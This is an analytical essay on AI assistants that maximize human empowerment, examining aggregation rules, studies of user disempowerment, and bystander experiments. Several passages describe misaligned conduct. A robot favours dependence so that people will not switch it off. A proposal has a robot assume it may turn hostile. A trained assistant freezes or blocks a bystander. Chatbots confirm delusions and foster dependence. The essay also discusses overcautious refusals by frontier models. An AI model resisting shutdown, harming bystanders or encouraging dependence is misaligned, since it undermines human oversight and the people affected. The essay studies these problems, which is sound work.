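| Destroy button works if the person would press it in fewer than (with no pausing) | 1 step in 400,000 | 1 step in 6,000 |

The people who most need the robot are therefore the least able to switch it off. In this model, pausing the robot never helps anyone achieve their other goals, because the robot assumes its presence is useful.

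### Planning to fail

Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot doubt its own reliability. A designer would add a chance of failure at every step to the robot's learned model of the world. If the designer keeps that chance fixed, the robot can't learn to ignore it, even after working well for a long time.

In the mildest version, the robot assumes that it may stop working, temporarily or for good. Heitzig and Potham suggest a failure rate above 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, that is more than 1 percent per step. If the failure is permanent, the robot expects to be absent for at least about half of the discounted future, which is enough to make it prefer the skill-preserving design even under the plain average.

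The robot could also assume that it may start acting at random, or that it may turn hostile and try to minimize human power. The designer represents hostility by reversing the sign of the score from the moment of corruption. Assuming that it may turn hostile gives the robot a reason to limit its own power before anything goes wrong, because a hostile robot can use everything it controls against people, while a broken one only stops helping.

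It could also give the robot a reason to leave the destroy button working. Suppose a hostile AI would reduce the dependent person to 0 bits, while destroying the AI would leave them with 2. Assume also that the future is a single step, that the AI has a 1 percent chance of turning hostile, and that the person always presses the button if it does. Leaving out the extra bit from the button itself, the button improves the score under Heitzig and Potham's rule as long as the chance that the person presses it needlessly is below about 3 percent.

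Heitzig and Potham don't test the proposal or say what probability of hostility the robot should assume. If the designer sets this probability too low, the robot will still encourage dependence. If it is too high, the robot will refuse useful work, because a hostile version could misuse most of the abilities that make the robot helpful.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

Sharma and colleagues studied how people give up control to an existing AI, although not one trained to maximize empowerment. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

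A conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. After a first program had filtered out irrelevant conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings in a validation test were within one level of a human's. Anthropic gives these rates for the severe level:

| What the conversation could distort | Example of severe potential | Rate |
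|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the AI | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild potential was much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe dependency, in which users said they couldn't get through the day without the AI. Moderate or severe potential occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software.

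In many of the third group's conversations, users asked what to say to a partner or relative, Claude wrote the whole message, and they appeared to send it unchanged. Some came back with regrets such as "it wasn't me". Channel capacity would include every message these users could have requested, while effective empowerment would be almost zero for those who always send what Claude writes.

Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018 percent of conversations that users had acted against their values, and in 0.048 percent that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. The true rates are probably higher, since people may not notice such effects or return to report them.

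The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted, or judged something, against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. An assistant trained to win approval could therefore learn to encourage some of the same behaviour.

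The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the rise came from changes in the chatbot, its users or the kinds of people who leave ratings.

### A loss that no single conversation shows

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose influence step by step. In Sharma and colleagues' summary, AI systems would outcompete people at work and in producing culture. The economy and culture would then depend less on human participation, and people would become less able to keep either in line with human values.

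Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which people working without AI compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. The teams could displace them by being more efficient, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

An assistant that measures each person's power separately could contribute to this loss. Suppose the workers in a factory can halt production by striking together. They then hand their jobs to AI systems, and each worker gets an assistant that can carry out 4,096 requests. Each worker's score rises to 12 bits, although a strike would no longer stop production. Even if the measure had counted a successful strike as one more outcome for each worker, losing that outcome would lower each score by only about 0.0004 bits.

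Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also measure groups' power to reach shared goals, but their own formula adds up only the power of individuals. A group measure could include the loss of the strike, but if it weighted all goals equally, the strike would be only one goal among thousands.

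## Whose empowerment counts?

An assistant that works for one person also affects bystanders, the people it doesn't work for. A manager's scheduling assistant might keep the manager's week flexible by reserving all the good meeting rooms, leaving colleagues nowhere to meet. The example comes from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, in which Claire Yang and colleagues study how assistants affect bystanders.

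The 2026 version of their study uses 400 randomly generated grids, each five cells by five, with walls, movable boxes, a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant. Boxes hem in the user at the start. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goal, and whenever one of them reaches it, a new goal appears somewhere else. The researchers trained the assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment and then measured what this did to the bystander:

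disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a randomly acting assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if the difference is positive. To estimate empowerment, the researchers simulated each move the bystander could make, let everyone move at random for two more steps, and calculated how much the final position revealed about the first move. Because the assistant also moves at random in this simulation, the estimate reflects where it has put the boxes but not how it would respond to the bystander's next move.

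For comparison, the researchers trained a second assistant to help the user reach their goal. They call this goal inference, although their appendix says that the assistant could observe the goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 layouts per row:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
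| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant that affected the bystander only by chance would do worse than a random one in about half of all layouts, so the five figures between 43 and 61 percent are hard to interpret. The other three are clearer. Goal inference with the power to freeze nearly always harmed the bystander, while an empowerment-maximizing assistant that could move any box usually didn't. In the first two rows, the difference between the objectives could easily be due to chance.

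### Four ways to harm a bystander

Yang and colleagues examined the layouts where bystanders lost most. In one, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it. This happened with the empowerment objective but not with goal inference, probably because an assistant working towards a definite goal has less reason to stop in an arbitrary place.

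An assistant that could also pull boxes moved them from the edges of the grid to form a narrow passage, then stood there until the user came that way. It learned to do this in only some training runs.

In a third layout, the bystander began in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box from anywhere, but left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. The bystander lost less under the empowerment objective, because reaching the corner was one of the things the user might do.

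Finally, an assistant with the power to freeze the bystander used it whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removes. Adding this power raised the rate of harm under goal inference from 58 to 96 percent. Under the empowerment objective, the rate went from 31 to 27 percent, a change within the margin of error. They think the empowerment assistant has no need to stop the bystander's movements because it already allows for them when it calculates the user's empowerment, by simulating a bystander who moves at random.

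That explanation is a hypothesis, and it depends on a detail of the simulation. Suppose the user can step through a doorway or wait, and the bystander wanders into the doorway half the time. If the user chooses each option equally often, the user's final location carries 0.31 bits of information about the choice, because a user who is still in the room may have waited or may have found the doorway blocked. If the bystander is frozen away from the doorway, the location carries 1 bit. An assistant that correctly simulated the effect of freezing the bystander would therefore have a reason to do it. It would lack that reason only if the simulated bystander kept moving after the assistant had frozen the real one.

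The random assistant used for comparison may also have frozen the bystander sometimes. If so, the trained assistant had an easier standard to meet in the last row than in the others.

Yang and colleagues also prove when harm must occur. They define a trade-off action as one that raises the user's long-term empowerment and lowers the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant takes 20 more such actions than the random one, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.1 bits. If everything else it does raises the bystander's empowerment by at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. Designers can learn from the result what to look for, but it mostly just adds up gains and losses. To apply it, they already need to know what the assistant will do and how much each action lowers the bystander's empowerment.

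### Adding up both people's empowerment

The simplest remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. The idea comes from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), which added joint empowerment to the ordinary reward of cooperating programs so that they would learn to react to each other. The paper notes that empowerment doesn't measure whether a reaction is good, and relies on the ordinary reward to encourage good ones.

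Yang and colleagues also tested the sum on 110 layouts in which people had to fetch a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a far higher share than in the first experiment. Maximizing the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer, and both changes were statistically significant.

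The assistant needs information about what each bystander can do before it can add up their empowerment. Getting that information may be realistic for a housemate, but hardly for everyone in a railway station.

Another possibility is to give everyone their own assistant. Research on programs that each raise their own empowerment suggests that this could go well or badly. In work by Philippe Capdepuy, summarized by Salge and colleagues, one agent could sometimes gain empowerment only if another lost it, but in other cases selfish maximization left everyone with high empowerment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, two agents joined by a tendon cooperated if they were about equally strong, but one came to dominate if their strengths differed. If assistants behaved the same way, people who could afford a more capable one might gain control while their neighbours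 lost it.

### A rule that favours the least powerful

Adding up everyone's empowerment values one person's tenth bit as much as another person's first. An assistant that maximized this sum would take away someone's only remaining bit of empowerment to give slightly more than one bit to someone who already had nine.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power differently:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all people

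Here I is one person's power in bits, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the rule favours the least powerful. With ξ = 1, each person adds a penalty of 2^(−I), as each step did in the one-person version of the rule. A smaller total penalty gives a higher score. The earlier rule for two people who might give way or hold out is a special case of this formula.

| Power of two people | Plain sum | Heitzig and Potham's rule (ξ = 1) |
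|---|---|---|
| 10 bits and 0 bits | 10 | −0.0014 |
| 11 bits and 0 bits | 11 | −0.0007 |
| 10 bits and 1 bit | 11 | 0.997 |
| 5 bits each | 10 | 4 |

An extra bit for the first person changes almost nothing, while an extra bit for the second raises the score by about 1.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. The axioms require the score to depend only on individuals' power, treat everyone alike and rise whenever anyone gains power. People who have the same power under two options don't affect which option ranks higher. Reducing everyone's chances of success by the same factor doesn't affect the ranking either. Adding a person with unlimited power leaves the score unchanged, because the formula is about disempowerment and that person isn't disempowered. One person's power in unconnected areas of life adds up.

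Either of two additional axioms completes the derivation. The first requires the score to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. Welfare economists use the same principle for income. The second requires that some losses be so serious that no gain to one other, equally powerful person can make up for them.

So if everyone has 1 bit and somebody loses it, gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 other people can't make up for the loss, however large those gains are. This protects the person against the gains of one other person if ξ = 1, and of 1,023 if ξ = 10. But the gains of enough people can still outweigh the loss. With ξ = 1, the loss of somebody's only bit is exactly offset if 1,024 people go from 10 bits to 11. With ξ = 2, it would take about a million people.

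The rule usually favours sharing resources equally. If each unit of money buys 1 bit, splitting ten units evenly between two people scores 4, while giving them all to one person scores about 0. Giving everything to one person can score higher if a smaller share is useless. Suppose two patients each have 0 bits, and an operation that would give one of them 5 bits costs all ten units. Splitting the money achieves nothing and scores −1, while paying for one operation scores −0.04. Because the rule treats everyone alike, it gives the assistant no reason to choose either patient over the other.

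Heitzig and Potham's rule also gives the assistant no reason to favour its owner. Suppose the owner has 3 bits of empowerment, a bystander has 0, and the assistant can give either 2 more bits to the owner or 1 to the bystander. Simply adding up everyone's bits favours helping the owner. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, helping the owner raises the score from −0.17 to −0.04, while helping the bystander raises it to 0.68. The bystander in the corner would get out, but someone who bought such an assistant might find it spending most of its time helping strangers.

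### One more person lowers the score

We derive from the formula that adding anyone to the population lowers the score, because every person with finite power adds a penalty. With ξ = 1, one person with 2 bits scores 2, but two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of only 1. Each doubling of the population at this setting lowers the score by 1 bit, so everyone would need twice as many options to keep the score where it was.

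This gives the assistant a reason to prevent births, apart from the options that parents lose. Suppose a couple have 5 bits each, which gives a score of 4. A child with 2 bits would reduce the score to 1.7. Even if having the child gave both parents unlimited power, the score would be only 2.

Preventing the birth would reduce the score too, because it puts one of the couple's goals out of reach. If each of them has 32 goals and loses one, the score falls from 4 to 3.95. The assistant would therefore stop them from having the child unless it expected the child to have about 9 bits from the beginning.

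As the survival calculations showed, the rule protects life only if the assistant keeps counting people after they die, at 0 bits. But then every birth adds someone who will later be counted as dead. With a discount factor of 0.999, a person who lives for 1,000 steps with 10 bits adds a total penalty of 0.6 while alive and 368 after death. Counting the dead therefore removes the reward for letting people die, but makes the penalty for a birth several hundred times larger.

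A designer could use a different way of combining people's power:

| Method | One person with 10 bits | The same person and another with 2 bits | Eleven people with 1 bit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Heitzig and Potham's rule | 10 | 2.0 | −2.5 |
| The same rule with the average penalty | 10 | 3.0 | 1 |

The plain sum favours births, but it ranks eleven people with hardly any choice above one person with a great deal. Derek Parfit called a similar result about happiness the repugnant conclusion. Averaging the penalties makes population size irrelevant if everyone is equally powerful, but a newcomer with less power than the others still lowers the score. Averaging also violates Heitzig and Potham's axiom about newcomers with unlimited power, because they would now raise the score.

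The assistant could also plan only for people alive today and keep them on its list after they die, so that births and deaths would not change the list. But the assistant would then have no reason to preserve anything for people born later. It could let a forest disappear if nobody alive today would miss it.

Heitzig and Potham expect very large settings to raise problems of population ethics and of deciding who counts as human. But births already raise problems of the first kind in a setting with just a couple and one child.

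### Gaming the list of people

If nine people have 10 bits of empowerment each and a tenth has none, the score is about 0. If the assistant's model omits the tenth person, the score rises to 6.8. As with the dead, leaving someone out has the same effect on the score as making them all-powerful, so no help the assistant could give the tenth person would raise it above 6.8.

The people most likely to be missing from an AI's model are also those with the least power, such as newborn babies, patients in a coma or residents who appear in no official record. Heitzig and Potham fear that training could produce convenient errors in the model, and leaving out powerless people would be another such error, even if nobody intended it.

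An assistant that maximizes a plain sum of people's empowerment has an incentive to count too many people. Classifying a thousand fake accounts as human, at 10 bits of empowerment each, would add 10,000 bits to its total.

People could also game the rule by appearing weaker than they are. With ξ = 1, someone who has 10 bits but convinces the assistant that they have only 1 counts 512 times as much as before. They might hide their savings or a second assistant.

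Comparisons between people also depend on which goals the model lists for each person. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, note that an objective based on attaining goals can be gamed through the choice of which goals to count. Suppose a model lists 1,024 goals for Anna and 32 for Ben because its training data describe lives like Anna's in more detail. If both can reach every goal on their lists, Anna has 10 bits and Ben has 5. The assistant would then give almost all its help to Ben, although the only difference between them may be how much people have written about lives like theirs.

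The lowest possible power score also affects whose empowerment counts. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to belong to at least one goal, so each person has always attained at least one goal and their power can't fall below 0 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this requirement in their analysis of a single person, so someone who can't attain any listed goal has a power of minus infinity. If a designer dropped it for several people, one person with no attainable goal would outweigh everyone else put together.

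### Children and future generations

Under the rule, a child with 2 bits counts 256 times as much as a parent with 10. In a dispute about bedtime, an assistant that counted only present power would almost always side with the child, but one that also counted later power might side with the parent if it predicted that a tired child would learn less at school.

Childhood differs from other kinds of inequality because nearly everyone who is powerful now was once a child. Whether the score reflects this depends on the order of the calculation. Heitzig and Potham first combine everyone's power at each moment and then combine those totals over time. In an appendix, they describe the reverse order, calculating each person's power over a lifetime and then combining the results across people.

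Suppose there are two people and two periods. In one case, Ann has 0 bits in both periods and Ben has 4. In the other case they take turns, so each has 0 bits in one period and 4 in the other. With ξ = 2, the other parameters set to 1 and no discount, the scores are:

| Order of calculation | Ann always has less | They take turns |
|---|---|---|
| People first, then time | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Time first, then people | −2.0 | −1.2 |

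Only the second order distinguishes a disadvantage that lasts a person's whole life from one that everyone bears in turn. If ξ were 1, the two orders would give the same result. Heitzig and Potham chose the first order partly because it measures humanity's power at each moment, which helps in comparing generations. They also say that the first order is more common in applied economics, while the second is more popular among philosophers.

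Discounting also reduces the weight of future generations. If one step is a year and the discount factor is 0.99, a penalty 100 years from now counts for 37 percent as much as the same penalty today, and one 500 years from now counts for less than 1 percent. The assistant would accept a serious loss of power for people living 500 years from now in return for a small gain today.

### Groups and states

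The rule counts only individuals' power, so a family, a company or a state has no weight of its own. Suppose a government official has 20 bits of power and somebody else has 0. Reducing the official to 10 bits adds about 0.001 to the total penalty, and giving the other person 0.0014 bits would offset that. That trade may sound attractive if the official is a tyrant, but the official might run the fire service. The assistant would protect the fire service only if its model predicted that many ordinary people would lose power without it.

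Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could also count the power of groups, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of people. Ten people can form 1,023 different groups, counting individuals as groups of one, and 30 people can form about a billion. If every group adds a penalty, most of the total penalty will come from groups of strangers who have never tried to do anything together. Someone would have to decide which groups matter, and groups would have a reason to lobby to be included.

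Another method treats all humans as a single actor. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that its measure of one person's empowerment can also be read as the empowerment of everyone other than the assistant. The group gets only one score, so if two people's choices are independent, 10 bits for one and 0 for the other count the same as 5 bits each.

### Who sets the weights

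Heitzig and Potham's axioms don't determine ξ. Someone could accept every axiom and choose a value at which gains for a few hundred comfortable people outweigh the loss of one person's last remaining choice, or a value at which gains for a billion don't. Even an assistant that is agnostic about goals needs a value for ξ, because it has to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

Myers and colleagues warn designers to take care over whose empowerment they maximize, because power has historically been distributed unequally. What people can do depends on what they already have. An assistant that maximized the sum of everyone's empowerment might therefore raise the total most easily by helping people who own property, speak the majority language and have no disability, which would widen existing gaps.

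Yang and colleagues chose equal weights for the user and the bystander, and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritize. A more general objective would be

user's empowerment + λ × bystander's empowerment

With λ = 0, the assistant ignores the bystander, and with λ = 1, it maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. At λ = 0.5, it would take 2 bits of empowerment from the bystander whenever that gave the user more than 1 bit, even if those were the bystander's last 2. Users and bystanders are likely to disagree about λ, and since users pay for the assistant, a company has a commercial reason to keep λ low.

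## What if people use the added power to do harm?

Someone who could destroy any combination of a town's eight bridges could bring about 256 different outcomes, which is 8 bits of empowerment. Someone who could build any combination of bridges on eight empty sites would also have 8 bits. Channel capacity counts outcomes and goal-attainment power counts goals, and both count a ruined town the same as a thriving one.

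If somebody uses the added power to destroy bridges, the harm comes later and falls mostly on other people, thousands of whom can't cross the river. An assistant can take that harm into account only if its objective includes those people and it predicts the destruction.

### One bit gained, ten bits lost

Suppose a tool adds 1 bit to its user's power, but a single misuse takes 10 bits from everyone, including the user. An assistant that considers only its user's power would supply the tool unless the chance of misuse exceeded 10 percent, because above that point the user's expected loss is greater than the 1-bit gain. If the misuse harmed only other people, as theft from strangers would, the assistant would supply the tool however likely misuse was.

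Now suppose the assistant adds up the power of a million people and can offer each of them the tool. Each tool still adds 1 bit, but a misuse removes 10 million bits in total, so the limit on the chance of misuse falls to about one in ten million.

Giving everyone their own assistant doesn't produce the same restraint. If each of the million people has a 1-in-100,000 chance of misusing the tool, an assistant that counts only its own user will supply it, because refusing would deprive the user of 1 bit and reduce their expected loss by only 0.0001 bits. When every assistant does this, somebody will almost certainly misuse the tool, and everyone will lose 10 bits after gaining 1.

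Heitzig and Potham's rule, which gives extra weight to people with little power, is stricter still. Suppose everyone starts with 10 bits, the assistant supplies either everyone it counts or nobody, and only the first misuse does damage. With the rule's parameters set to 1, the limits on each person's chance of misuse are roughly:

| People counted | Adding up bits | Heitzig and Potham's rule |
|---|---|---|
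| The user only | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
| Eight billion | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 8 trillion |

These limits are so low because one misuse harms everybody. By contrast, if a car adds 1 bit to its driver's power and a crash would take 10 bits from one other person, the limit under plain addition is 10 percent, however many people the assistant counts.

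### Where would the forecast come from?

Counting other people's empowerment doesn't help if the assistant doesn't expect misuse. As with the gambler, channel capacity at a single moment doesn't take into account what the user will do, so an extra tool can't lower the user's score.

Effective empowerment relies on records of behaviour, which provide little evidence about rare disasters. A million uses without a misuse would still be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a misuse rate of 3 in a million, which is 30 times the limit of one in ten million. The assistant would need about 30 million uses without a misuse to rule out a rate above the limit, and it would have to supply the tool to collect that record.

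Goal-attainment power includes a forecast of how other people will behave. When Heitzig and Potham calculate one person's chances of attaining a goal, they average everyone else's behaviour over all the goals they might have. Suppose the list of possible goals contains 1,000 goals, and one of them would lead a person to misuse the tool. The assistant then expects each person to misuse it with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and withholds it from all million people. If the designer deletes that goal from the list, the predicted probability of misuse falls to zero, apart from mistakes, and the assistant gives everyone the tool.

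A goal-agnostic assistant makes the same forecast for a nurse as for someone who has just threatened the neighbours. A realistic average over people's goals would require weighting each goal by how many people have it. To distinguish the nurse from the person who made the threat, the assistant would have to estimate what each of them intends, and it is supposed to work without such estimates.

### Would the assistant withhold dangerous tools?

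Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to be cautious with dangerous tools, and strictest with those that could harm others, but they don't analyse this hypothesis formally. It applies only if the assistant gives weight to people's future power. They also leave for later research the question of how much one person can influence what others can attain.

Their formula supports the hypothesis in some cases. Suppose a tool adds 1 bit of power to a user who has 10, and misusing it would take all the power from one person who also has 10 bits. The assistant withholds the tool if the chance of misuse exceeds about 1 in 2,000, whether the victim would be the user or somebody else. If the misuse would harm 100 other people this way, the limit falls to about 1 in 200,000.

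The limit also depends on how much power the victim has. It is 1 in 7 if a misuse would take 2 of the user's own 10 bits, but about 1 in 1,500 if it would take somebody else's last 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect the extra strictness because their rule is averse to inequality, and that reason applies here.

But the same aversion can make the assistant more permissive. Suppose the user has 0 bits and the tool would give them 1, while misusing it would take all 10 bits from another person. The user's first bit reduces the total penalty by 0.5, and the other person's loss increases it by about 1. The assistant would therefore supply the tool even if the chance of misuse were 49 percent. If it simply added up bits, it would supply the tool only if that chance were below 10 percent.

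Soft maximization weakens the restraint further. Heitzig and Potham make the probability of each action proportional to 2 raised to the power β × score, where β sets how strongly the assistant favours higher scores. Suppose withholding the tool scores 3 bits more than supplying it. With β = 1, the assistant would supply the tool one time in nine, and someone who asked ten times would have a 69 percent chance of getting it. With β = 10, it would supply the tool about once in a billion requests.

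### Grave mistakes without malice

People can also do great damage without meaning to. One commenter on Cannell's LessWrong essay worried that an AI might empower people to make a mistake. Cannell agreed that this could lead to a worse future than if a perfectly aligned AI made the decisions itself. But he didn't think the outcome would be that bad, and he expected an empowering AI to help people foresee the consequences of their actions.

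Another participant thought giving people more power could be extremely bad, because they can use it to kill, maim or torture. Cannell replied that if the AI empowered humanity broadly, this was the same as claiming that it would be extremely bad for humanity to advance without AI. The participant answered that societies deliberately limit dangerous power, for example by restricting weapon sales, and that it would be terrible if an AI taught people a simple way to build a nuclear weapon at home.

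Cannell thought such limits, like fences and restrictions on addictive drugs, could protect more empowerment than they remove. The calculation for a million people supports this, provided the AI counts all of them and predicts the harm. His comparison with unaided progress is weaker, because an AI could give millions of people abilities that only a few would otherwise have had, and one of those people would be enough to cause a disaster.

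Mistakes are easier to predict than malice, because an assistant that allows for human error can expect a person to sometimes press the wrong button, even if it doesn't know what that person wants. It can then ask for confirmation. If a person presses a dangerous button by accident one time in 100, and each slip is independent, they would press it four times in a row only once in 100 million attempts, which is below the limit of one in ten million.

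However, a malicious person would press it all four times, and so would someone who believed a disastrous plan was good. Better predictions could change the second person's mind, as Cannell hopes, but only if that person believed them.

### What developers withhold

OpenAI and Anthropic also have to decide which abilities to give to whom, though they don't build their models around an empowerment score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the first model the company has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

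OpenAI released Astra widely but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews and repairs code but refuses more advanced requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra refuses a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

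Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 also restrict some biology research that could serve either good or harmful purposes. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) places it at the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk, which concerns known weapons, but not at the higher one, which concerns new weapons. A model at the lower threshold could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the company redirects most cybersecurity tasks to an older model. Anthropic also runs verification programmes for professionals in biology and cybersecurity.

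Unlike a goal-agnostic assistant, both companies therefore decide in advance that some outcomes are worse than others, and they collect evidence about who is asking and why.

Such evidence is never perfect, and the errors fall mainly on harmless people. Suppose 10 people in a million would misuse a tool, and a check catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. The risk among those who pass falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 million, which is close to the limit in the earlier calculation. But the check turns away about 10,000 harmless people, roughly a thousand for every misuser it stops.

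OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including defence against attacks. Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, while it works to reduce false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had earlier cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. If that figure is right, Anthropic later decided to allow most of the requests it had been blocking.

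### The case for wider access

Restrictions can also leave people less able to protect themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that attackers will increasingly use AI whatever OpenAI does, so defenders should get strong tools first. Daybreak is the company's programme for approved defenders.

The best evidence for this view is a list of flaws that OpenAI says it found with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. The list includes a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser, which Google has fixed, and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system, which OpenAI is working with others to repair. Fixing these flaws also protects people who never had access to the model.

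OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5 percent for the standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders and attackers can send identical requests, so a model that relies only on the request has to refuse both or help both. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from leading AI models.

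This evidence comes from a company that, according to Fortune, sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. It shows that the model finds real flaws, but not how many attacks the repairs prevented. Because OpenAI requires identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations, the evidence also supports giving access to approved defenders more than giving it to everyone.

Supporters of vetting disagree on how many people to admit. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that OpenAI offered an earlier security model to thousands of verified users, a week after Anthropic restricted its more powerful Mythos model to 11 organisations. A small programme lowers the chance of misuse but leaves out defenders who don't yet know they need access.

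Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, may have been one of them. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, it reportedly tried to respond with only the ordinary commercial version of Claude. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi blames Hugging Face for not applying for an exemption from the restrictions. But a company that discovers the restrictions during an attack has little time to apply.

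The disagreement depends on two quantities: how much access raises the chance of an attack, and how much it reduces the damage. Suppose that without access there is a 5 percent chance of an attack that costs everyone 10 bits. Leaving aside the tool's other benefits, the expected losses might be:

| Who gets the tool | Chance of an attack | Loss per person if it happens | Expected loss per person |
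|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 10 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Approved defenders | 6% | 3 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Everyone | 20% | 2 bits | 0.40 bits |

With these invented figures, giving everyone the tool is better than giving it to nobody, because the chance of an attack quadruples but the damage from an attack falls to a fifth. If the damage fell only to 5 bits, the expected loss would be 1 bit, twice the loss with no access.

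The balance between attack and defense probably differs between fields. Once programmers fix a software flaw, they can send the fix to every affected computer within days. Protecting people from a new disease may require developing a vaccine, testing it and giving it to them one at a time.

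## Does ignoring people's goals escape Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law can apply to a proxy whether or not it includes a guess about anyone's goal. An assistant that never estimates what someone wants can't get the estimate wrong, but its objective can still be unsafe to optimize hard. The copilot's hovering in Lunar Lander didn't come from a wrong guess about the pilots' goal, since its reward already favoured landing at the flags.

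### Do all long-term goals lead to power?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that empowerment largely escapes the problem. People with very different long-term goals need many of the same things first, such as health, money and knowledge. The further ahead they plan, the more alike their best plans become. Empowerment estimates progress along this shared path, so an AI could serve people's long-term goals by raising it, without a detailed model of their values. In symbols, the claim is

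best plan for Σₜ γᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ best plan for Σₜ γᵗ V(wₜ), as γ approaches 1

Here wₜ is the state of the world at step t, P is the person's power in that state, and V is the value they place on that state. Cannell also expects human values to drift, so any error in modelling them would grow with time. An AI that allowed for this would assign probability to many possible future goals, and Cannell argues that maximizing empowerment amounts to serving all of them at once.

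*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines the idea that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney describes a situation by the probabilities of different outcomes that an agent could bring about in it. If one situation offers everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick it, but not certain to. If the range is wider in every direction, as it might be for someone who gains money or energy, the agent will almost surely pick it. But real choices rarely look like this, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its goals.

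Suppose there are five rooms, and an assistant can give a person either a key or a lift. The key reliably opens two of the rooms. The lift serves all five, but it goes to the intended room only 80 percent of the time and otherwise to one of the other four at random. If each person wants one particular room, and all five are equally popular, 60 percent of people are better off with the lift. If each person only wants to avoid one particular room, everybody is better off with the key, because the lift would take them to that room 5 percent of the time. Channel capacity is 1 bit with the key and 1.2 bits with the lift, so an assistant that maximizes it would choose the lift in both cases, although the right choice depends on what people want.

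Convergence also doesn't show how much power an assistant should pursue. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that most people sometimes pursue money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world. An assistant that maximizes people's empowerment has no such limit on how much power it pursues for them.

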